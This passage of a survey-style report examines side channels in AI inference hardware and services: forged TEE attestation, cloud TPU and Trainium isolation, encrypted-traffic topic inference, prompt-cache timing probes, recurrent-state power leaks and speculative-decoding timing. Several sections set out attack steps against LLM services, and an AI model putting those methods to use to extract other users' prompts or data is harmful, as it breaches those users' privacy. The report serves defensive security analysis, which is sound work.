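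With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The researchers also defeated attestation for NVIDIA GPUs without breaking anything in the GPU, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. In the key-release scheme that Bartock and colleagues describe for NIST, a broker that accepted a forged report would give the attacker the model's decryption key.

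The attacker has to install the interposer by hand, which rules out most outsiders. But confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the people who run the data centre, and some of them can open a server. The attacker also doesn't have to open the machine that holds the victim's data, because a key taken from one processor can sign false reports about other computers until Intel or AMD learns it was stolen and revokes it.

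Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the flaw, according to SC Media. Intel states in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. It later updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of false reports from the researchers' demonstration. AMD took the same view in its bulletin AMD-SB-3040 and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post.

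A real fix would need new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the weakness to the encryption circuit inside the processor, which software can't change. Intel once sold PC processors whose memory encryption varied with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued the feature partly because it was slow.

A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper would expect protection against a device on the memory modules, but Intel, which would have to provide that protection, excludes it. Intel also leaves much of the defence against software side channels to the customer, as its reply to the TDXRay attack showed.

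### Apple's deployment on Google Cloud

Apple uses this technology in a large service but does not treat it as sufficient. Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes how the service now also runs on NVIDIA GPUs at Google Cloud, with Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

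Apple writes that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" against attacks from outside the virtual machine, including side-channel attacks. Its main addition is to hold the host computer's firmware and operating system to the same rules as the software inside the virtual machine. Confidential computing normally treats the host as hostile and lets the provider run anything there, including a program that watches the staging buffer. Under Apple's rules, nobody may have privileged access to the host's firmware and operating system while they run, and Apple plans to publish all the programs for outside researchers to inspect. A program that watched the buffer would have to be in the published software or get past the checks.

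Two further measures would make an attack like TEE.fail harder. Apple keeps a permanent, verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a key stolen from a processor elsewhere should not be enough to add a fake machine. Attestation also depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies wherever a compromised component could be used to extract user data, so an attacker who had recovered Intel's signing key would still need to defeat the other company's hardware.

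Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from a leak inside the service. A dedicated process receives each request first, and the software that runs the models restarts after a short time, which leaves an attacker less time to collect measurements. The keys that identify the service are in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so an attacker can't probe them by sending requests.

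These descriptions come from Apple and include no test results, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026. Most of the measures govern software and the origin of the hardware. Someone using a current probe next to a server doesn't need to run a program on the host or forge a report, so preventing this attack still depends on who can enter Google's buildings.

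## Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium in the cloud

Google runs its Gemini models on its data-centre TPUs and also rents the chips to customers, as Amazon does with Trainium. Nobody seems to have published a side-channel measurement of either chip, or of Microsoft's comparable Maia. Public information about how these chips are protected comes mostly from the companies, plus one outside review that Google commissioned.

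### Why the lack of attacks proves little

These chips almost certainly give off usable signals, such as the jump in response time that Park and colleagues measured on a recent TPU. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that custom accelerators may leak information through regular patterns in their power use and electromagnetic emissions. Nobody has established whether an outsider could measure these signals well enough to learn about another customer's work.

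For most of the TPU's history, outside researchers could rent one over the network but couldn't place a probe next to it, so they have had little chance to test it for physical leakage. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. A researcher working with such a customer, or a thief on its staff, could try on a data-centre TPU what Kurian and colleagues did on the Edge TPU.

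Cloud providers' doubts about an attack are also a poor guide to whether it works. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, report that providers were sceptical of cache attacks in public clouds because the attacker has to run on the same machine as the victim and deal with noise from other programs. The researchers developed ways around both problems and extracted information from another tenant on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on shared servers. Their attack used a CPU's cache, so it isn't evidence about TPUs, but an attacker targeting TPUs would face the same two obstacles.

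In slides on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, Google (2025) describes hardware and software that smooth out swings in power draw. This might reduce leakage by blurring the signal that Kimpson picked up from an NVIDIA GPU's power cable. But Google presents it as power engineering and gives no security results, and smoothing slow swings may leave faster ones intact.

### Private AI Compute

Google's most detailed public account of TPU security concerns a service for its own users. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how Gemini models process sensitive data from phones, such as messages, audio and screen contents. Google promises that nobody except the user can get at this data, Google included. A request travels as follows:

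1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay that hides the phone's internet address. Cloudflare and Fastly, two network companies, run the relays.
2. A front-end server at Google receives the request inside an enclave, another name for a TEE. An AMD processor isolates the enclave and encrypts its memory.
3. A second enclave chooses a TPU machine and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
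4. The TPU machine runs the model on the unencrypted request.
5. A further enclave checks the answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone.

The machines also check one another's attestation before they exchange any data.

The TPU machine in step 4 is what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", not an AMD-style enclave. Google considers its privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE". The checks on the machine's software rely on a Google security chip called Titan, and only approved workloads can run. Even in an emergency, nobody can open a shell, the command line administrators normally use to control a server.

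An intruder who takes over the host computer of an AMD enclave still finds only encrypted memory, whereas Google's hardened platform relies on keeping the intruder out. Google gives no assurance in its description that the data would be unreadable to someone who managed to run their own program on the platform despite the checks. It lists memory encryption among its defences against physical theft of data, but doesn't specify whether this covers the TPU's own memory.

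The hardened platform's rules may help more against side channels than encrypted memory does. Most of the attacks between cloud customers need a spy program on the victim's machine, and a machine that runs only approved programs would not run one. The rules do not stop an attacker from putting a current probe on the power cable or watching the network.

Google also restricts what may leave the system through monitoring, logs and crash records, and by default allows nothing out. It doesn't say whether this restriction covers power and temperature readings, which operators routinely collect from their servers.

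### What the outside reviewers examined

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, give the effort as 100 person-days:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the system, including the TPU platform (April–May 2025) | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between the phone, the front end and internal servers (June–September) | 20 |
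| Relay, front-end code, software ledger, crash records and outgoing connections (June–September) | 44 |
| Public report | 15 |

The reviewers had 21 days to cover the TPU platform and five other parts of the system, and they studied the platform's design. They report no tests of a TPU's emissions, its timing or contention between jobs. The ten consultants worked remotely, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), so they could not have probed a chip. The scope also excluded the AMD platform that isolates the enclaves, so the review provides no assurance against side channels in the CPU half of the system either.

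Several other checks depended on Google's cooperation. To check that crashes don't leave user data behind, the reviewers watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs, because they had no access of their own. They reviewed more than 370 permitted outgoing connections quickly and with little context. They recommended that Google also test the running system to confirm that the controls work as designed. These limits aren't unusual for a commercial review of this size, but a customer can't cite the review as evidence that TPUs resist side channels.

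The reviewers, Anderson and colleagues, conclude that Google has "robustly limited the risk" of exposing user data, unless Google as a whole organisation decides to expose it. They consider that exception unavoidable because the TPU has to work on unencrypted data, and whoever designs the chip could build in a hidden way to copy it. Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip's designer, as would splitting each computation among several companies so that none of them sees the data. But these methods can so far handle only simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

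At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it had admitted could verify that the servers ran the approved software. Google publishes digests of its programs, short fingerprints that change if the program changes. Outsiders can use a digest to confirm that two copies of a program match, but not to see what the program does. Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to include the service in its vulnerability rewards. If the rewards cover the hardware, they could lead to the first independent leakage tests of a data-centre TPU.

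### The timing leak in the relay

The side channel the reviewers found was in the system that hides users' identities. A phone first proves to one server that it is a genuine device and receives an anonymous token. It then presents the token to the relay, which forwards the phone's encrypted query to Google. The first server never receives the query, and the inference server processes it without receiving the device's identity.

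Someone who can read the timestamps on both servers might be able to match them, because the phone repeats the whole procedure for every new prompt. Suppose a query always arrives within two seconds of the phone's first contact. If 500 phones make contact every second, each query has about 1,000 possible senders. If only one phone makes contact per minute, each query will usually have only one.

Heavy traffic gives less protection to people with unusual habits. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who regularly uploads large documents, which an insider could recognise by their size. Suppose there are a million equally active users and each query has 1,000 candidate senders. When the same person sends a second large query, each of the other 999 candidates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on the new list too, so on average about one of them remains. After a third query, the sender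 is almost always the only person on all three lists. This works only if the insider knows that the three queries belong together, which the system conceals for ordinary requests.

The reviewers rated the flaw's exploitability as low but its overall risk as medium, the highest rating they gave any finding. In a response printed in the review, Google calls the risk "theoretical" and argues that the large number of users adds enough noise to make matching difficult. The reviewers agree that the volume of traffic makes an attack much harder, but they still consider timing the most prominent risk to users' privacy in the system, because a lone insider could attempt an attack with little chance of detection. They understood that Google was developing a mitigation.

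They also note that the service doesn't pad messages before encrypting them, so an observer on the network can infer the length of each request and answer. They advise developers of especially sensitive applications to add padding.

### A TPU with confidential computing

In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for customers who want a TEE that includes the accelerator. AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the system combines Google's existing TPU 8t with AMD server processors, which check each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

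The protection, as AMD describes it, resembles NVIDIA's confidential mode. Prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit, while the running TPU relies on hardware isolation. That would leave the computation's timing and power draw unchanged. Google claims almost no loss of speed, which suggests that the system doesn't pad or slow down the work to disguise it.

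Independent researchers cannot yet test the 8tx, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists as "Coming soon". TechRadar reported that important security details remained unpublished, and Google's documentation at the time still ruled out connecting TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

Some customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the technology reduces the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' buildings. The choice of AMD matters most here, because AMD excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail from its protection. A model owner who places weights in somebody else's building would therefore want to know what protection Google has added against a technician who opens the server.

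### What Amazon rules out

AWS's undated page *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives a specific account of how Amazon prevents side channels between customers of EC2, its virtual-machine rental service, but the account concerns CPUs. Most instances have their CPU cores to themselves for as long as they run, so another customer's program never shares a core or its level-1 and level-2 caches with them. The one exception is A1, an older instance type whose level-2 cache serves several instances.

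A cheaper category, burstable, lets customers use the same core one after another, and AWS clears the leftover state at each switch. Customers never share memory pages in either category.

Some instance sizes do share parts of the larger last-level cache, though not at the same moment. A customer can check this, because AWS shows each instance the real layout of the processor. On a typical Intel server with two processors, an instance half the size of the largest one doesn't share this cache with anyone.

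These rules stop many attacks. For example, one customer can't time another's use of Intel's matrix unit without running a program on the same core. But AWS doesn't mention contention for memory controllers, which alone let Song and colleagues detect activity on a GPU that had no link to their own.

AWS also doesn't discuss accelerators, the links between them, or power draw. Trainium customers may well get isolation as careful as that for CPU cores, but they can't infer it from rules about CPU cores. A Dedicated Instance removes co-tenants who share the server's memory or power supply. However, a model spread over several servers would still send data over the network between them, and the page doesn't cover who else uses that network.

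AWS closes by calling its own expertise "a good place for customers to place their bets" on future risks. Customers can weigh that advice against the published design rules for CPUs, but they have much less to weigh it against for Trainium.

### Two ways to protect an accelerator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes two designs for running a model without exposing the model or the user's data to the cloud provider.

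In the first design, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, proves what it is running and turns off its debugging and measurement features. In the stricter version, only the accelerator holds the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it can't read. In the other version, a CPU enclave decrypts the data first and encrypts it again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential mode works this way, and the TPU 8tx appears to as well.

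The second design is for accelerators that have no such protection. A CPU enclave takes control of the accelerator, which becomes an extension of the enclave. The hardware can enforce this by accepting commands only from the enclave's CPU cores, or by using memory that one side can write and only the other can read. A simpler option is to make the whole virtual machine the enclave, but then the customer has to trust everything in it, including the operating system.

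Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridged design "not airtight" because data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. They refer to side-channel attacks, but someone who tapped the connection could read the data directly, as in the Hermes attack on a GPU.

| Design | Where the data is unencrypted | What an outside observer might still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| TEE in the accelerator, which alone holds the key | Accelerator | Size and timing of transfers, power draw, emissions |
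| TEEs in both the CPU and the accelerator | CPU enclave and accelerator | The same, plus any leakage from the CPU enclave |
| CPU enclave bridged to the accelerator | CPU enclave, connection and accelerator | All of these, plus the data on the connection |

Performance counters can undermine either design. The paper lists them among the features an attacker might use to bypass the protection, and warns that leaving them on could expose data on the accelerator. MoEcho relied partly on such counters.

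The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the links between accelerators. That is a large omission for anyone running a frontier model, which needs many chips. Google calls a cluster of directly connected TPUs a pod, and an Ironwood pod has 9,216 of them. AMD states that data on the 8tx stays encrypted in transit, but it is unclear from this statement whether that includes traffic between TPUs.

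Private AI Compute is hard to place in either category because Google explains how a request reaches the TPU machine, but not how the data gets from that machine's CPU to the TPU.

### Questions for a provider

A customer can't measure most of these things from inside a rented machine, but can ask about them before signing a contract. Under a confidentiality agreement, large customers may get answers that a provider wouldn't publish.

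- Which parts of the hardware do other customers use while my job runs? The answer should cover the chip, the server, memory controllers, links between chips and the power supply separately. Google rents out TPU pods in slices, and Google Cloud describes a slice as a dedicated part of a pod. Dedicated chips are reassuring, but a customer should also ask whether traffic from neighbouring slices can ever cross the same links.
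- Where is my data unencrypted, and who could attach a device there? "Encrypted in transit" may or may not include the connection inside the server and the links between accelerators.
- Who can read the accelerator's power, temperature and performance counters, how often do the readings update, and how long does the provider keep them? Daily averages reveal little, while readings every few milliseconds could show when the model is working.
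- Which attacks does the protection exclude? "Physical attacks" is too vague an answer. The customer should ask specifically about a clamp on a power cable, a device on the memory modules and a technician with permission to open the server.
- Has anyone measured leakage from this generation of chip while it ran a model like mine? A certificate or design review doesn't answer this, as the NCC Group report shows. A useful test report would name the signals measured, the number of traces and the position of the observer.
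- May I hire someone to run such a test, and may they publish the result? A provider that refuses physical access could still allow a test between two accounts that the customer controls, with one running a known model and the other looking for changes in its own timing.

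## Response times and encrypted traffic of language-model services

Someone on the network can learn about a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted packets, and an ordinary customer can learn about other customers by timing the answers to their own requests. Neither attack requires a probe, a shared chip or a program inside the data centre. Most of these leaks come from the software that serves the model, so they affect services on GPUs as much as those on custom accelerators.

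### Packet sizes and the topic of a conversation

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides the text but only adds a fixed number of bytes to its length. If a service sends one token per packet and two packets are 160 and 165 bytes long, the second token is probably five characters longer than the first. Packet sizes therefore reveal something about the content of a query, whereas the timestamps in Google's relay could reveal who sent it.

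In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested how much an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi could learn in this way. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 phrasings of the question, 100 times each, to 28 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

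Each attack's score is the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags. A score of 100% means that the attacker can find every conversation about the topic without a false alarm. Scores were at least 97.8% for half of the models and ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100% for Mistral Large. The paper's text puts 17 models above 98%, but its table shows only 12.

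False alarms matter more to a surveillance agency than this score does, because few people ask about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. The projected precision was 100% for 17 models when the attacker aimed to catch a fifth of the relevant conversations. When the attacker aimed to catch half, precision stayed at 100% for eight models and fell to 10.5% for four others.

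That steep fall suggests that the projection rests on very little data. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test questions would produce the 10.5% figure, since it equals 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against an expected 0.5 correct detections. Even if the test had produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 13 per 10,000, and nearly everyone the attacker flagged would then be innocent. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

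For most models, the leak came mainly from packet sizes. With Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while times alone gave at most 64%. The variation therefore comes from the words of the answer and how the service packages them, rather than from any property of the chip.

### What padding removes

After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI added a field of random text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. Microsoft's Azure did the same, and Mistral added a similar field. On one model at Azure, the added text lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. xAI also fixed the problem, while several other providers declined to act or never replied.

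Random padding works less well over a long answer because the randomness averages out. If a service adds between 0 and 31 characters to every token, the size of one packet reveals little about its token, but over 400 tokens an observer can still estimate the average token length to within about half a character. Padding every packet to the same size would remove this signal but increase traffic.

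McDonald and Bar Or simulated two other defences on GPT-4o mini. Sending tokens in groups of five reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, though it worked much better on most other models. Grouping also makes the text appear in bursts. Adding fake packets reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic.

*NetEcho* (2025) reports recovering about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations from encrypted traffic, despite the padding and obfuscation that providers have deployed. Those conversations cover fewer subjects than a general chatbot's, which makes their content easier to guess, so the result doesn't directly contradict Microsoft's more reassuring assessment.

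The traffic can also reveal which model is in use. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models on their own server. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. Rewording the prompts made identifying the model less accurate but didn't prevent it. All the exchanges came from 60 prompts, and a commercial service would add noise and perhaps padding.

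### How a shared prompt cache reveals other customers' text

For every token, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values and stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, because it uses them again for each later token. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same entries for that opening. Many services keep these entries for a few minutes or longer and reuse them for new requests that begin the same way. The model then processes only the rest of the prompt, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

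*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how this reuse can cross from one customer to another. The serving software divides a prompt into blocks and looks each one up by a code calculated from its text and the code of the block before. Nothing in the code identifies the customer. An attacker can use this as follows:

1. A victim sends a prompt, and the service keeps the cache entries.
2. The attacker sends a guess at how the prompt begins and asks for only one token in reply.
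3. If the reply comes faster than usual for a prompt of that length, somebody has probably sent the same text recently.

The attacker's own guess enters the cache too, so repeating the same guess to average out noise doesn't work.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, and another sent prompts with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them a customer could get a faster response because a stranger had sent matching text. At OpenAI, this affected a model that converts text into numbers for search, while the chat model shared its cache only within an organisation. At least five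 providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's search model is decoder-only, meaning that each token depends solely on earlier ones. Response times showed that prompts with the same opening but different endings shared a cache, which is possible only with this design. OpenAI had not disclosed this part of the architecture, but an ordinary customer could infer it from response times.

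Learning an unknown prompt is much harder than checking a guess. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token, so they failed to extract prompts word by word. In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) made guessing easier by attacking a medical form with six fields in a fixed order. The attacker tries values for one field until a fast reply confirms a guess, then moves on to the next field.

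With a limit of five minutes and 5,000 requests per minute, the best methods recovered the exact disease field in 62% of cases and the whole form in 12.5%. The tests used simulated users on the researchers' own server, and the attack doesn't reveal whose form it was. Each additional cached block also shortens processing only slightly. Processing time is roughly proportional to n × (n − k), where n is the prompt length in tokens and k is the number of tokens already cached. For an 800-token prompt and 16-token blocks, one more cached block saves only 2% of the time needed with nothing cached.

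Some services also return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one, so an attacker needs to guess only the gist of the earlier question. For legal questions, Zheng and colleagues succeeded in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the area of law.

### Separate caches, or a disguised hit

The time difference arises in the serving software's cache, and the attacker observes it in replies to its own requests. Encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker is one of the parties to the connection. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists rate limits among the defences. These would slow the attack on the medical form, which took about 1,100 guesses per victim with the method that recovered the most complete forms, but they do much less against someone who only wants to check one document.

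Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers. Gu and colleagues expect this to reduce reuse only slightly, because strangers rarely send the same long text. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, point out that one account can serve many people, such as the users of a reseller or an application. The provider can separate those users only if the application identifies them, and each further division of the cache reduces reuse. Sharing only non-sensitive text is a compromise, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that everyone who sends a text marked as sensitive must still wait for the full computation.

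A provider might instead keep the shared cache and delay fast replies to hide cache hits. Sun and Xiao show that this fails because a server works through its queue in steps. When it can skip part of one request, every request behind it moves forward. On an idle server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can surround a guessed prompt with requests that need little computation and time those, even if the provider delays the reply to the guess itself.

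Sun and Xiao tested the attack on one server at up to half its capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, the attacker's chance of correctly reporting that a text was cached exceeded the chance of a false report by at least 98 percentage points. Reducing that gap to 10 points with random delays would require an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the length of the text. They also prove, more generally, that customers can't gain noticeable speed from one another's text without learning something about it. A provider could still use a shared cache to save computing, but to prevent the leak it would have to make customers wait as long as they would without one.

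### Models that keep a running summary

A KV cache grows with every token. Some newer models replace part of it with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that each token updates. The state mixes information from the whole conversation, so a service can't remove one sentence's contribution from it.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, measured how much private information a model's recurrent state retains. They read 0.17% of a small Qwen model's state and identified which of four private facts each person had supplied, with 84% accuracy in one run and 89% in another. After 24 more turns on other subjects, accuracy was 42%, compared with 21% when they removed the fact from the history.

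Reading the state directly requires access to the server's memory, so the researchers also looked for a signal they could observe without that access. They ran a mixture-of-experts model on an NVIDIA A100 partitioned with MIG and used an account without administrator rights that could read the whole GPU's power draw. The private history changes the state, which changes the experts the model chooses for a harmless follow-up.

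To make this visible, they processed one victim session together with 15 identical reference sessions. With six experts per token in each layer, the reference sessions required 40 layers × 8 tokens × 6 experts = 1,920 blocks of expert work. In one test, the victim's session added between 209 and 465 blocks, depending on how much its experts differed from the reference. This extra work kept the power draw high for longer.

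From these readings, the researchers estimated the ages of 60 fictional authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. In that run, only the recurrent state carried private information. The error was 9.6 years when the service kept its complete caches, as it would in normal use. The attacker also had to be able to continue the victim's session, and the measurements took more than five minutes per person.

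This leak differs from the prompt-cache attacks because the observer needs a power reading from the machine. On the researchers' machine, even a program confined to one MIG instance could read the power of the entire GPU. Padding packets or fixing the rate at which text reaches the user wouldn't affect the leak. A provider could hide whole-GPU power readings from customers, but they would lose a monitoring tool. It could also clear the state between sessions, but it would then have to process the history again.

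### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens. The large model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as producing one token, and keeps those before the first mistake. If drafting five tokens takes 10 milliseconds and checking them takes 30, the service produces five tokens in 40 milliseconds when all five are right, but only one when the first is wrong. Text therefore arrives faster when the small model can predict it.

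Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, were the first to turn this into an attack. In open-source systems, they distinguished medical from programming conversations with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after several messages, using only the time between packets. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions equally fast, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy questions twice as fast as hard ones. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier that also used packet sizes told the two topics apart about 80% of the time from a single answer.

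Grouping tokens offered little protection. Claude 3 Opus sometimes sent several tokens in one packet, which initially held the attack to 60% accuracy on two known prompts. Carlini and Nasr then used the packet sizes to count the tokens, and accuracy rose to 100%. But changes to a service can make the attack obsolete. On GPT-3.5, a classifier trained on one day did no better than guessing when tested a month later.

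An attacker who can add text to somebody's prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr searched for a question about a secret number that the small model always answered with "no" and the large model usually answered correctly, so a delay after the first token indicated that the answer was "yes". With their best wording, an attacker could tell in 97% of cases whether a guess at the first digit was correct, without seeing any of the answer.

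Later work found the same pattern in the number of tokens sent at once. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. The table shows their accuracy for four drafting methods at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Drafting method | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
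|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

More recent research, including *Speedbumps* (2026), studies inputs designed to make the drafts fail. These inputs slow a service down rather than reveal what its users write.

The decoding software causes the timing variation, which remains visible on the network despite encryption. Padding hides packet sizes but not delays. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at each fixed interval, or an empty message if no token is ready. A 10-millisecond interval adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. An 80-millisecond interval increases traffic by less than 10% but delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds.

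If a service sends messages at a fixed rate, an observer can still see when the answer ends unless the service keeps sending empty messages afterwards. A co-tenant on a GPU server can estimate an answer's length from delays in main memory, but anyone on the network can estimate it by counting packets. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that used the number of tokens to infer the target language of a translation.

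### What faster and more regular chips change

Packet sizes reflect the length of the words in a response, which doesn't depend on the chip running the model. Groq uses its own custom accelerators, and the Whisper Leak attack still scored 99.7% on one model there from packet sizes alone. The attack scored at most 60% from packet times, but its scores on DeepSeek's own service differed similarly between sizes and times, so the result doesn't show that Groq's chips hide timing better.

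Faster chips shrink the time saved by a shared cache. If a chip were ten times as fast as the GPU that Sun and Xiao used, the 68-millisecond difference would fall to about 7 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could more easily hide. An attacker could compensate by using longer texts. Sun and Xiao also found that the shortest text an attacker can detect gets longer as a server processes more tokens per step. Some serving software raises the number of tokens per step on GPUs with more memory.

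A chip with more regular timing could make the remaining differences easier to see, because there is less noise. Custom accelerators that use programs compiled for a few input lengths might also turn a gradual difference into a sudden one. Caching the start of a prompt could save no visible time if the rest still needed the same program, but a great deal if the rest fit a program for shorter inputs. Regular timing also doesn't prevent leakage through power. Fu and colleagues built a circuit that always read the recurrent state in the same order and at the same speed, but its power draw still revealed the private fact for 51 of 64 people, compared with about 16 by guessing.

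Fixed-rate output also adds more overhead on faster chips. At one token every 80 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 80 seconds, even if the chip could produce it in two seconds. Sending a token every two milliseconds would preserve the speed, but the service would have to fill the gaps with empty messages whenever the small model's predictions were wrong.
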